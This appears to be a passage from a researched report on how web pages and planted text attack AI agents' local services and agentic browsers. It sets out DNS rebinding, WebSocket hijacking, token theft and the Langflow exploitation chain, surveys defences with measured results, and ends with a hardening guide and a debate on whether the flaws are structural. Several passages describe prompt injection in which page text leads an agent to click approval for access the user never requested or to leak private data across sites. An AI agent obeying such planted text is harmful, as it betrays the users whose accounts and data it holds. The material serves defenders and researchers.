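According to Thompson, Chrome treats a web page opened from a file on the computer as if it came from localhost and doesn't apply the restrictions to it. An attacker can therefore avoid the prompt by persuading someone to download and open such a file.

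The rule governs websites, so it doesn't fit browser extensions well. An extension that can run scripts on a page could use any permission the user has given that page. An extension that works through a vendor's website, as in the Dispatch attack, doesn't need the permission.

A headless browser has no user to answer the prompt, and Google's and Mozilla's launch notices don't explain what it does when it would normally show one. The closest documented case is Android WebView, the component that apps use to display web pages. WebView has no way for an app to answer new kinds of permission request, so Chrome's developers made it grant this one automatically. The website prompt would therefore not protect an agent that browsed through WebView. Android is adding a separate permission for the app itself, but that would not distinguish between the websites the app opens.

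A browser's permission system also has no effect on requests that don't come from a web page, such as those from an agent's own tools or from another program on the same device. Firefox for iOS had a flaw of this kind. According to Vulners' *Sensitive user data could be leaked to other applications through Reader mode*, the browser used a local web server without a login to display articles in its simplified reading view. Another app on the device could request any web address through that server and receive the page as the signed-in user would see it. Mozilla fixed the flaw in version 151, around the time it began rolling out Local Network Access on the desktop.

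## How can an agent's local service be built so that web pages cannot command it?

Local Network Access doesn't help when the user clicks "Allow", browses with Safari, or runs an agent whose tools send requests without a browser, so the developer of a local service has to assume that hostile requests will arrive. The service can keep its port and check every caller, or it can use a channel that web pages cannot open.

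### Checks on an open port

The simplest check compares the Host and Origin headers with short lists of accepted values. The code in Model Context Protocol's *transport security*, part of the official Python library for MCP, checks the Host header first and returns error 421, meaning the request reached the wrong server, if the name isn't on the list. It then checks the Origin header and returns error 403 if the website isn't on the list.

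A service needs to check both the Host and Origin headers. A Host check can't detect a web page that addresses the service as 127.0.0.1, and an Origin check can miss a DNS rebinding page, which can send a GET request without an Origin header. ExMCP, an MCP library for the Elixir programming language, accepts requests without an Origin header, so it relies on the Host check to stop rebinding.

These lists cause no trouble when everyone reaches the service as localhost. They can block people who connect through a tunnel, from a container or from another computer, because the request then contains a different name. ExMCP fills in the Host list automatically for a server that listens only on localhost, but a developer who builds the library into a larger web application should write the list by hand. A developer in a hurry may allow every name, which turns the check off.

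Small mistakes can also defeat the checks. Jupyter Server compared only the beginning of the origin. A comparison that ignores the port would let in pages served by any other program on the same computer. OpenClaw's developers put checks on some routes but not others. It is safer to run one check on every request before the service decides which function to call.

Programs outside the browser can send any headers, so the service also needs a secret. The service generates a long random value each time it starts, gives it to the legitimate client and refuses requests without it. A copy in an old log file stops working when the service restarts.

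Delivering the secret is the hard part. A command-line tool can read it from a file that only the user's account can open. A dashboard can receive it in the link that opens the page, but a bookmark of that link stops working after a restart. MCP Inspector avoids this by inserting its token into the page on every load, but a DNS rebinding page could read the token unless the server checks the Host header before sending the page.

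Developers also sometimes mistake an identifier for a secret. Cline's terminal endpoint required callers to supply session identifiers, but another endpoint sent these to anyone who connected. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that a server must not treat a session identifier as proof of who is calling.

A secret does not protect the service if an attacker can run a script inside the page that holds it. The same guide describes such an attack on setups like the Inspector's, in which a proxy launches stdio servers. The attacker exploits a flaw in the client's web page to run a script there. The script reads the proxy's token and uses it to make the proxy start any program the attacker chooses.

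Rate limits matter mainly when the secret is a password that a person chose. OpenClaw exempted loopback callers from its limit, which made the ClawJacked attack possible. But if a service simply removes such an exemption and counts failures by address, any website can lock users out of their own agent by deliberately guessing wrong, because the user and the hostile page both connect from 127.0.0.1. The service can prevent this by refusing unknown origins before it checks the password. Offering only random tokens is better still, because the limit then hardly matters.

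Finally, the service can ask the user to approve each new client. After approval, it has to recognise the client by a key or token, because other programs can copy a name or share an address. Chrome asks for the user's approval before a coding agent can control a browser that is already open. According to Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents*, the user first turns on remote debugging in Chrome. When the agent's MCP server asks to connect, Chrome shows a dialog, and the session starts only if the user clicks "Allow".

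Approval prompts take the user's time and attention, and they fail if the user approves without reading. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice warnings and frequent prompts led to less secure behaviour.

An agent may also give the approval itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes an attack in which the user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. Planted text on the page says an "access review" is holding up the export and tells the agent to choose the default positive option on the next screen. That screen belongs to another site, and choosing the option grants access the user never mentioned. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that browsers' safeguards, such as asking before a site uses the camera, also rely on the assumption that a person performs each action.

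An approval request should therefore appear where the browsing agent can't click, such as in a separate operating system window. It should also give the user enough information to decide. The Model Context Protocol requires applications that install local servers with one click to show the exact command in full and wait for explicit approval.

### Designs without a port

With stdio, the client and the server exchange text without a port. The drawback is that only the client that launched the server can use it, so a second editor, a phone app or a browser page can't connect.

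Developers lose the protection of stdio when they put a program that listens on a port in front of a stdio server, as MCP Inspector does. For these proxies, the Model Context Protocol recommends running the servers they launch in a sandbox (an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer), logging their use and requiring extra authorisation for dangerous commands.

A Unix domain socket lets several clients share one running service. It appears as a file, and the developer can set its permissions so that only the user's account may connect. Browsers give web pages no way to open one. Windows named pipes work similarly, but Windows can let other computers connect to them, so the service should explicitly refuse remote clients.

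Sockets and pipes suit command-line tools and editor plug-ins. They are awkward for programs in containers, which need access to the socket file, and useless for an ordinary web dashboard. They also don't protect against other programs running under the user's account, including an agent that can execute code.

A browser extension can reach a local program through native messaging, so the program doesn't need to open a port. Chrome starts the program as a separate process and communicates with it over standard input and output, as Google explains. The program's installer has to register a file that lists the extensions allowed to use it. According to Google's *Native messaging*, this list can't contain wildcards, so a developer can't allow every extension by mistake.

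This makes installation harder, since the user needs an extension as well as the program. The extension must also check who is calling, because if it passes on messages from web pages unchecked, a page can still command the program. Claude in Chrome had this kind of weakness when it accepted instructions from other extensions and from a script on a trusted page.

### What each defence stops

The first three attacks in this table go through the user's browser. The fourth comes from a script on a page an agent has opened on the same computer, and the last comes from the agent's tools.

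| Defence | Blind cross-site request | WebSocket hijacking | DNS rebinding | Page script in an agent's browser | Request made by the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host check | No | No | Yes | Stops rebinding only | No |
| Origin check | POST yes, GET not always | Yes | POST and WebSockets yes, GET no | Same as in the user's browser | No |
| Random secret | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an open page contains it | Yes, unless an open page contains it | Only if the agent can't get the secret |
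| Rate limit | Slows guessing | Slows guessing | Slows guessing | Slows guessing | Slows guessing |
| Approval of new clients | Yes, if the user refuses | Yes, if the user refuses | Yes, if the user refuses | Yes, if the agent can't click "Allow" | Not if the agent can use an approved client's key |
| stdio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the agent is the client |
| Unix socket or named pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the agent can run code as the user |
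| Native messaging | Yes, unless the extension relays it | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the extension relays it | Not if the agent can run code as the user |
| Virtual machine or container for browsing | No | No | No | Yes, if it can't reach the host | Yes, if it can't reach the host |

The Origin check leaves a gap for GET requests, which the service can mostly close by never changing anything in response to one. It can also check the Sec-Fetch-Site header, as OpenClaw's browser-control service does.

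The Origin check works the same way in an agent's browser as in the user's, despite what Microsoft wrote about AutoJack, because a headless browser also reports the page's origin.

Stdio has a "No" in the last column, even though it is the most closed of these channels, because the client at the other end is usually the agent itself. If planted text causes the agent to misuse a tool, the request still arrives through the proper channel from the proper caller.

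Sockets and native messaging are slightly safer because a tool that can only fetch web addresses can't open a socket or write to another program's standard input, though a tool that runs code can do both.

### Keeping the browsing agent away from local services

A virtual machine has its own loopback address, so a page or agent inside it that connects to 127.0.0.1 reaches the virtual machine, not the user's computer. This separation fails if the virtual machine has another route to the host and a service on the host accepts connections over that route.

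Containers normally have their own loopback address, separate from the host's, but developers sometimes let a container share the host's network, which removes the separation. Some container software also provides a special host name that programs in the container can use to reach services on the host.

A separate user account is easier to set up but protects less. It can keep the agent away from the user's files, including any that hold a secret, and from Unix sockets. But all accounts on a computer share the loopback address, so the agent can still connect to an open port. A separate account therefore works well only when combined with a random secret.

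All of these make the agent less convenient, because it loses access to the user's files and logged-in browser sessions. For short experiments, Microsoft suggests Windows Sandbox, a lightweight virtual machine that discards its contents when it closes.

The agent's fetching tool can also refuse local addresses. This is harder than it sounds. Model Context Protocol gives advice on the related problem of a malicious server that supplies login addresses for an MCP client to fetch:

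- The client should block loopback and private addresses, but developers should avoid writing the check by hand, because the same address can appear in octal, hexadecimal and other forms that a simple check misses.
- It should check every redirect, since a public address can forward the client to a local one.
- It should consider looking up the host name once and using the same answer for the check and the request. Otherwise an attacker can return a public address for the check and a local one for the request, which is DNS rebinding aimed at the agent's tool instead of a browser.

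A proxy for outgoing traffic can apply these rules to several tools at once. But browsers commonly bypass their configured proxy for loopback addresses, so the developer has to change that setting for the agent's browser.

### Limiting what a command can do

An attacker who gets past every check can do only what the endpoint allows. MCP Inspector and AutoGen Studio both accepted the name of a program in the request, so a single request could run any program. It is safer to store the commands on the server and let the caller choose among them. The caller can then choose "run the tests" but can't specify which program that runs. Microsoft advises developers to treat any value that a model's output can influence as if an attacker had written it.

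Some tools can't work with fixed commands. For example, a program for testing MCP servers has to start servers its developer doesn't know about. Microsoft recommends a list of permitted programs for this case, but the list has to cover whole commands, including their arguments. Many MCP servers start through a general tool such as Python, which runs whatever code its arguments specify. If the list permits Python but lets the caller choose the arguments, the caller can run nearly anything.

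Permissions can also limit what a server does after it starts. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each MCP server come with a list of the resources it needs, such as particular files or network addresses. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to everything else. The researchers generated these lists automatically from the source code of popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied confirmed 80.9 percent of the lists as correct without changes. Enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

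Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't stop misuse within the granted permissions. It would stop a weather server from reading the user's private keys. But a server whose purpose is to run commands needs permission to do so, and an attacker who reaches it can use that permission.

### Limiting which sites an agent may use

An agentic browser can do harm through websites alone, so researchers and browser makers have proposed limits on what an agent may read and change during a task.

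*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's version, Agent Origin Sets, which keeps two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may also click and type on sites on the second. If a page contains a frame from a site on neither list, the model never receives the frame's contents. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a separate model decides whether the site is relevant to the task.

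This separate model doesn't receive the text of web pages, so an attacker can't plant instructions for it directly. But the main model does read web pages and proposes the sites, so an attacker may be able to make a bad proposal look relevant. Google's first version also tracked only the list of sites where the agent may act. Parker gives no success rates for attacks against it.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another. In the main test, an agent handled private information on a page such as an online bank, then visited a second page containing planted instructions to disclose it. The attack worked in 99 of 150 runs on ChatGPT Atlas. On BrowserOS with the model GPT-5.4, hand-written attacks succeeded in 3 to 42 percent of runs when the second page imitated Reddit, and in 81 to 100 percent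 when it imitated a Google form.

The SOPGuard defence labels data with its origin and keeps the label when the model rewrites the data. If the agent is about to write the data into a page from another origin, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user. In its developers' tests on BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the rate of violations to zero and slowed the browser by 2 to 6 percent. However, users must also approve every legitimate transfer between sites, so they can develop prompt fatigue, as they can with other approvals.

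In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) limit the agent's actions instead. They found that blocking an agent from navigating to a site didn't work, because it could search for the site and click on the result. Their browser extension therefore checks the HTTP requests that the agent's actions produce. A policy might let the agent place Amazon orders only if they are below $50. The extension blocked the attacks in WASP, an existing set of tests, and added 7 to 15 percent to response times. Language models chose the right policies for a task more than 94 percent of the time.

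ceLLMate doesn't track why the agent makes a request, so if the user's task allows the agent to post comments, planted text can influence what it posts. It also requires the website's developers or a trusted third party to describe what each type of request does.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that separating origins is the wrong goal, because many useful tasks move data between sites, and an attacker can sometimes steal data without leaving one site, for example by getting the agent to post the user's account details in a public comment there. In SPIDES, website operators label parts of each page as trusted or untrusted and state who may read them. The software replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders, and the model that plans the actions receives the text only if it requests it. Once untrusted text has influenced the agent, the user must approve clicks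 and form submissions on sites where they may have an account.

The evaluation used 28 linked websites, 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. SPIDES stopped every attack, while 53 to 73 percent succeeded against SOPGuard and 5 to 7 percent against UCM, which hides from the planning model any text written by other users. SPIDES completed 67 to 86 percent of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

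The attack success rates against SOPGuard, zero in one study and 53 to 73 percent in the other, are compatible because Wang and colleagues counted only transfers between sites, whereas Zverev and colleagues also included attacks within one site. The SPIDES test also let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. This shows what a defence guarantees but overstates how often a real attacker would succeed.

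These systems could help protect a control endpoint that has a dashboard, since the dashboard is a website. If http://localhost:3484 is not on the list for a task, the agent can't go there and click. They help less against a script like the one in AutoJack, which opens its own connection without any action by the agent. SPIDES explicitly leaves cross-site request forgery to existing defences and assumes that websites have them, so the local service still has to check its callers.

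### A dashboard for a coding agent

A coding agent might have a dashboard on port 9100 that listens on every network interface and has no login. The dashboard would send the name of a program over a WebSocket, and the agent would run it. A simple GET request would stop the current task. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes a similar setup in the early MCP Inspector.

The developer wants to keep the dashboard in an ordinary browser tab, so the port has to stay. They can make it safe in eight steps:

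1. **Listen only on 127.0.0.1.** This stops other computers on the network from connecting directly. Web pages can still reach the port through the user's browser.
2. **Move the editor plug-in and command-line tool to a Unix socket or named pipe.** The port now offers only what the dashboard needs, so a web page can't attack the other functions.
3. **Check the Host header on every request.** The service accepts only `127.0.0.1:9100` and `localhost:9100`. This stops DNS rebinding.
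4. **Check the Origin header on every POST and WebSocket request.** The service compares the whole origin, including the port, and refuses a missing or "null" value. Stopping a task now requires a POST. These changes stop WebSocket hijacking and blind cross-site requests. The developer also serves the page and its commands from the same port, so the service never has to send CORS headers that let other origins read its replies.
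5. **Require a random secret.** The command-line tool opens the dashboard with a one-time code in the link. The page exchanges the code for a session secret, which it sends as its first WebSocket message and with each POST. This stops local programs that fake the headers. It also stops an agent's fetching tool, because loading the page without a code gives it no secret.
6. **Display all task output as plain text.** The agent reads websites and other people's code, so its output may contain an attacker's script. If the dashboard ran that script, it would have the right origin and could read the secret. A Content Security Policy, a header that tells the browser which scripts a page may run, provides a second barrier.
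7. **Replace program names with fixed actions, and ask for approval outside the browser.** An attacker who steals the secret can no longer name a program to run. They could still type an instruction to the agent, so dangerous actions need the user's approval in a window that neither a web page nor the agent can operate.
8. **Run the agent's browser and fetching tool in a virtual machine with no route to the port.** This stops page scripts and planted text from using those tools to reach the dashboard, even if the developer has made a mistake in an earlier step.

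The user notices few of these changes. They open the dashboard with a command instead of a bookmark and approve dangerous actions in a separate window. The virtual machine is the most demanding step, and a developer whose agent never opens web pages can leave it out.

A browser extension with access to every site could still read the dashboard and click its buttons, because it acts inside the real page. The approval window limits what such an extension can do. Instructions planted in the project's files also remain a danger, because the coding agent reads those files directly and may follow the instructions without using the dashboard.

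## Is the recurrence structural, or a sign of young software?

None of the eight steps that secure the coding agent's dashboard requires new technology. If developers start to follow such steps routinely, the flaws of 2025 and 2026 will look like the mistakes of a young field. People who call the problem structural expect such flaws to continue because of how browsers, the loopback address and agent software interact.

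### The structural argument

1. Every local service must identify its callers by itself. Cline's kanban server didn't, and nothing else kept web pages out.
2. The signals at hand (network address, Origin header, declared client type) only stand in for identity. In ClawJacked, a script on a web page got past the Origin check by calling itself the command-line tool.
3. Convenience creates exemptions for local callers. OpenClaw's adapter for Twilio offered one as a documented option.
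4. New clients and protocols keep adding paths. NVIDIA's NemoClaw could rely on an Ollama endpoint that had no login, as The Hacker News reported.
5. A patch closes one path and leaves the assumption behind it. According to GCVE (2026), OpenClaw's version 2026.3.31 fixed a flaw that let some clients keep administrator rights they had declared for themselves. In May, the developers had to fix another flaw of the same kind.

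If all five are true, these flaws will keep appearing as long as restricting who can command a local service depends on each developer's care.

Someone who blames the youth of the software can still agree that browsers have mostly left the decision to the server, that a header doesn't establish identity, and that agent software keeps adding components. The disagreement is about whether developers will keep granting exemptions and patching narrowly. These are habits, and people can drop bad habits after a few embarrassing disclosures.

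The word "structural" also has two meanings. When Suwansathit and colleagues call OpenClaw's flaws architectural, they mean that each of its components makes its own trust decisions, which the project can change by rewriting its code. The five premises describe a broader arrangement of browsers, operating systems and agents that no single project controls. OpenClaw's long series of fixes is good evidence about OpenClaw, but the same flaw in tools with no code in common is better evidence for the broader claim.

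### Most of these flaws were avoidable

MCP Inspector, Cline's kanban server and AutoGen Studio's endpoint all accepted commands without requiring a secret, although Jupyter Server already required a random token by default. In TechNadu's interview *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, Layani said that the Cline attack "is built from old parts" and described the flaw as a simple missing check. On this view, the vulnerability recurs because some developers omitted a check that a careful developer would have included, not because of a deeper problem.

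Suwansathit and colleagues give this objection some of its best support, even though they call the flaws architectural. They found that the fixes to OpenClaw's messaging adapters mostly removed code. The Telegram and Nextcloud Talk fixes deleted the lines that accepted changeable names, and the Twilio fix deleted the exception. None needed new cryptography. The researchers conclude that the correct design was available from the start and that developers passed it over for convenience, or because they hadn't thought the threats through. (Other parts of OpenClaw were harder to repair. The fix for its container settings added 691 lines and removed 6, because the project had been relying on Docker's defaults.)

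The objection is right about each individual flaw, but developers of a product with many entry points must get the check right at every one. If they do so 95 percent of the time, a program with one entry point has a 5 percent chance of a flaw. OpenClaw had 15 messaging adapters. With 15 independent chances of error, the probability of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent, and every new client or protocol raises it further.

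Inexperience also fails to explain the flaws in Vite and Jupyter Server, whose developers build web software, and everyone has had thirty years to learn about DNS rebinding. The objection does show that the flaws are easy to fix, since a random token would have stopped most of the web-page attacks on agent tools.

### More scrutiny produces more advisories

OpenClaw's 470 advisories reflect in large part how many people were looking for vulnerabilities, and an obscure program with identical code might have had none. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the project passed 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its January relaunch, before it had a mature process for handling security reports. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, and later ones arrived as more researchers joined in.

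This objection is valid for the counts, which aren't good evidence that agent software is getting worse. It is weaker against the comparison between unrelated projects. Once the notices about the TypeScript and Python MCP libraries were public, researchers presumably knew what to look for in other languages, so scrutiny helps to explain when the later notices appeared. But it can't explain why six official libraries had the flaw.

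Scrutiny also leaves a gap in the evidence, because nobody publishes a security notice about a local service that has checked its callers properly since its first release. Without knowing how many such services exist, a reader can't tell whether the documented cases are typical.

### Several attacks need unusual conditions

OpenClaw's maintainers called ClawJacked "serious, but conditional" because it worked only if the victim visited the attacker's page and the gateway password was guessable. Their advisory, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25469* (2026) reproduces, adds that the flaw did not by itself let strangers run code over the internet without logging in.

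Other attacks also worked only under certain conditions. *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes AutoJack as a chain of three minor vulnerabilities. It affected only people who had built AutoGen Studio from source or installed a pre-release. The attack on Claude Dispatch needed a malicious browser extension.

Some of these conditions are less restrictive than they sound. People open web pages all day, for instance, so the main obstacle in ClawJacked was the password. An attacker could reach users through advertisements. In a 2007 experiment, researchers bought 50,951 showings of an advertisement for about $30. If, purely for illustration, one viewer in 1,000 runs OpenClaw, one in five of those uses a password, and one in three of those passwords is on a common list, the advertisement would reach about 51 OpenClaw users.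 About 10 of them would use a password, and about 3 would have a guessable one. Those 3 would also have to keep the page open for about half a minute.

Three victims for $30 is quite a good return if each victim's agent has access to a company's source code, though a poor one for a criminal who wants thousands of victims. The attacker could also get a much better return by choosing a page that developers read. Cline's kanban server had no password, so an attacker could skip that step, but taking over the terminal still required a task to be running.

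### Much of the research comes from companies that sell defences

Oasis Security, Oligo, LayerX, Manifold and Forever Security all found the kind of flaws they offer to protect customers against. In the TechNadu interview, Layani goes quickly from discussing a missing check to describing a "massive structural problem". He then recommends that companies inventory their agents and restrict the agents' access, the kind of control Oasis sells.

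A commercial interest is a good reason to doubt the adjectives and forecasts, but much less reason to doubt the flaws, because the affected projects usually confirmed them. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, thanked Luz in their advisory on ClawJacked. The notices about the MCP libraries describe flaws in the projects' own code, which the projects had nothing to gain by inventing. University researchers who surveyed 6,137 MCP servers also found widespread failures to tie permission to a caller.

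Bias can also lead a vendor to understate a problem. Microsoft sells security products, but in the AutoJack case it was reporting on its own software. It said no release had contained the vulnerable endpoint, overlooking two pre-releases that had.

### Have criminals used these attacks?

Nearly all the known attacks on agents through web pages are researchers' demonstrations. The clearest exception involves Langflow, an open-source tool in which people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* describes how several weaknesses combined to let a web page take over a user's account. NIST's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail* gives the settings responsible, which affected versions up to 1.6.9:

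1. A user who is logged in to Langflow opens the attacker's page.
2. A script on the page sends a request to the Langflow address that renews logins. The browser attaches the user's cookie, because Langflow had marked that cookie as one to send with requests from other sites.
3. Langflow's CORS settings allow every origin and accept credentials, the same combination that GitHub's researchers found in Cognita. The browser therefore lets the script read the reply, which contains new login tokens.
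4. The attacker uses the tokens to reach Langflow's built-in function for running code.

CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* dates the first attacks to 23 January 2026, seven weeks after the flaw became public. CrowdSec is a security company that collects reports of attacks from its users' servers. On 21 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, citing evidence of active exploitation (The Hacker News, 2026). CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) also warned of active exploitation eight days later.

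CrowdSec can't confirm how large the campaign is, but thinks it is probably professional. An early copy of *Langflow* (2025), the company's tracking page for the flaw, lists 20 internet addresses, all belonging to home connections. CrowdSec takes these to be the connections of victims whose browsers were sending the requests. That fits the attack, though criminals also rent home connections to disguise requests they send themselves. For an older Langflow flaw that attackers could exploit directly, CrowdSec had counted 355 addresses by March 2026. The two figures aren't comparable, because the count for the older flaw covers a much longer period and consists of attackers' addresses, not victims'.

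The Langflow case shows that attackers will use a web page to take over an agent platform when they can. These accounts don't specify whether the affected copies ran on users' own computers or on servers elsewhere, so it is unclear whether any attacker reached a service on loopback.

There is little evidence on whether the loopback attacks have been used in practice. CVELogic, a site that compiles vulnerability data, lists three public references to exploit code for OpenClaw's January flaw. It also reports a standard estimate that puts the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at 0.05 percent. GCVE's record of the March flaw shows that CISA listed exploitation as "none" as of 29 April.

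This is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary web server. Requests to loopback never leave the computer, so a company that collects attack reports from internet servers won't see them, and nobody could have detected an attack from the logs of Cline's kanban server. Attacks could therefore go unnoticed, but that isn't evidence that they are happening.

### How request forgery declined

Careful developers could avoid cross-site request forgery and SQL injection, but both remained common for years. Changes to the shared software that developers build on did much to reduce them.

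A local service that trusts loopback connections makes much the same mistake as a website that accepts the login cookie on a forged request as proof that the user meant to send it.

In 2016, an internet draft proposed the SameSite attribute, which lets a website tell browsers when to withhold a cookie. Under its "lax" setting, a request from another site carries the cookie only if it takes the whole window to a new page and uses a method meant for reading, such as GET. Websites had to opt in at first, but in 2020 Chrome began treating every cookie without a SameSite setting as lax.

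In *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*, Compagna, Jonker and colleagues measured 3,534 popular websites around the time the SameSite default changed. In January 2020, 96 percent of the cookies these sites set for themselves had no SameSite setting, so the new default would cover them without any work by developers. Only about 10 percent of the sites changed their approach in response.

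The default protection can stop forgery of at most about 86 percent of requests that change something, because the other 14 percent use GET. Compagna and colleagues also tested 20 websites that had deliberately turned off the protection for their login cookies, and found request forgery flaws on nine of them.

There seems to be no good count of these flaws before and after the change. The OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks, dropped request forgery in 2017, three years before Chrome changed its cookie default. Compagna and colleagues quote OWASP's explanation that more frameworks (ready-made code for building websites) had secure default settings. The decline that OWASP recorded therefore came from framework defaults, and Chrome's cookie default later added a second layer of protection.

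Even this success is incomplete. Edge adopted lax by default in October 2020 along with Chrome's code, although PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, describes Chrome as the only major browser to apply it. Mozilla paused its version. The Mozilla engineer Frederik Braun, quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog, explained in 2024 that the change broke many websites unless browsers made a two-minute exception for new cookies, and that the exception left many attacks possible. A researcher at the German security institute CISPA calls SameSite good additional protection but says cross-site attacks are "by no means dead".

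### How SQL injection declined

A website typically gets data from its database by sending it an SQL query. If the program pastes a visitor's input into the text of the query, the visitor can type something that the database will read as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the program sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input only as data.

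Developers who wrote their own SQL had to choose to use parameterised queries, but libraries that generate SQL use them automatically. For many developers, this made the safe method less work than the dangerous one.

Figures for the decline are again poor. OWASP ranked injection first among web risks in 2017 and third in 2021, but the category includes other kinds of injection and absorbed cross-site scripting in 2021, so the ranking is only a rough guide to the decline of SQL injection.

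### Do the same conditions hold for agents?

In both cases, a few shared components handled most of the traffic and had reliable information to act on. A browser can detect whether another site caused a request, and a database library can distinguish the developer's text from a visitor's. Changing such a component protects programs whose developers have never heard of the attack.

| | Request forgery | SQL injection | Web page commanding a local port | Planted text steering an agent |
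|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Browsers and web frameworks | Database libraries | Browsers, and MCP libraries for some servers | Models and agent software |
| What it can go on | Whether another site caused the request | Which text the developer wrote | Whether a public page is contacting a local address | Nothing as reliable |
| Who allows exceptions | The website's developer | The website's developer | Usually the user | The user or a model |
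| Cost of a strict default | Some broken logins and embedded content | Rewriting old queries | Prompts, and some lost features | Many useful tasks stop working |

Web pages that contact local ports come fairly close to meeting the conditions. SameSite can't protect a service that has no login cookie, but Local Network Access applies the same idea to the connection itself, including connections to services that nobody has examined. The newer defaults in the MCP libraries resemble the secure settings in web frameworks, but they don't protect products with their own WebSocket interfaces, such as Cline's.

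The main difference is who can allow exceptions. When Chrome's cookie change broke a website, its developer could tell whether the site needed the old behaviour and could restore it with one setting. Private Network Access gave that choice to device makers, and Local Network Access gives it to users, who often can't tell whether an exception is warranted. Programs on loopback are generally easier to update than the printers and routers that Private Network Access would have cut off, so a browser might one day refuse loopback connections unless the receiving program has opted in.

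The comparison is weaker for planted text. Trail of Bits writes that with agents in the browser "we're essentially starting the security journey over again", and recommends the principles that worked for the web. Its proposed limit on which sites an agent may contact could work as a default. But language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps commands separate from data.

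Langflow shows the risk of opting out of a default, because its login cookie had the setting that turns SameSite off. Other defences protect a server only if its developers switch them on, including those based on Fetch Metadata, a set of headers that tell a server where a request came from and what it is for. Browsers have gradually adopted these headers since 2019, and OpenClaw's browser-control service uses one of them, Sec-Fetch-Site. *Fetch Me If You Can* (Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a simple rule based on these headers blocks every forged request from another site, provided that the server never changes anything in response to a GET. The rule isn't especially disruptive, either. In a case study the paper cites, covering more than 500 Google services, only 3 percent of endpoints needed an exemption.

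All major browsers now send the headers, but Bernardo and colleagues found that only 0.23 percent of the million most popular websites use them to reject requests. Many of the other sites have different defences, so the figure doesn't measure how many are vulnerable. Such low use is still a reason to doubt that local services will become safe mainly because good advice is available.

### What each explanation predicts

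The number of advisories will probably keep rising for a while whichever explanation is right, because more people will run agents and more researchers will examine them. A later fall might only mean that researchers had moved on. Other developments would better distinguish between the two explanations.

| What to watch | If the software is merely young | If the cause is structural |
|---|---|---|
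| First releases of new products | A falling share accept commands from any website, even among those that use no shared library | The share falls where a library has safe defaults and hardly changes elsewhere |
| Established products | New flaws become rare after a round or two of fixes | New flaws appear when the product gains a client, a protocol or a way to connect |
| Kinds of mistake | Missing logins disappear and little replaces them | Missing logins give way to exemptions, faulty comparisons and misused valid logins |
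| Routes | Attacks fade as local services start to check their callers | Attacks move to browser extensions, vendors' online services and agents' own tools |

The Dispatch attack already fits the structural column of the last row, since it used no local port. Weizman argues that the design behind it will remain after the feature is gone. But one case from a company with a commercial interest doesn't establish a trend.

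A yearly survey would be the fairest test. Researchers could collect every agent tool first published in a given year that opens a local port and start each with its default settings. They would then send it two harmless commands, one with an untrusted website in the Origin header and one with an untrusted host name in the Host header. Because the test would be the same each year, the result wouldn't depend on how many people were looking for flaws. Sending the commands without a browser would also keep browser improvements from hiding flaws in the tools themselves.

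Tools with hand-written servers would be the most important to watch. If 40 percent of them accepted a stranger's command in 2026 and 10 percent did in 2029, developers would have learned from experience. If 35 percent still did in 2029, while tools built on the MCP libraries had improved, the structural explanation would look much stronger.
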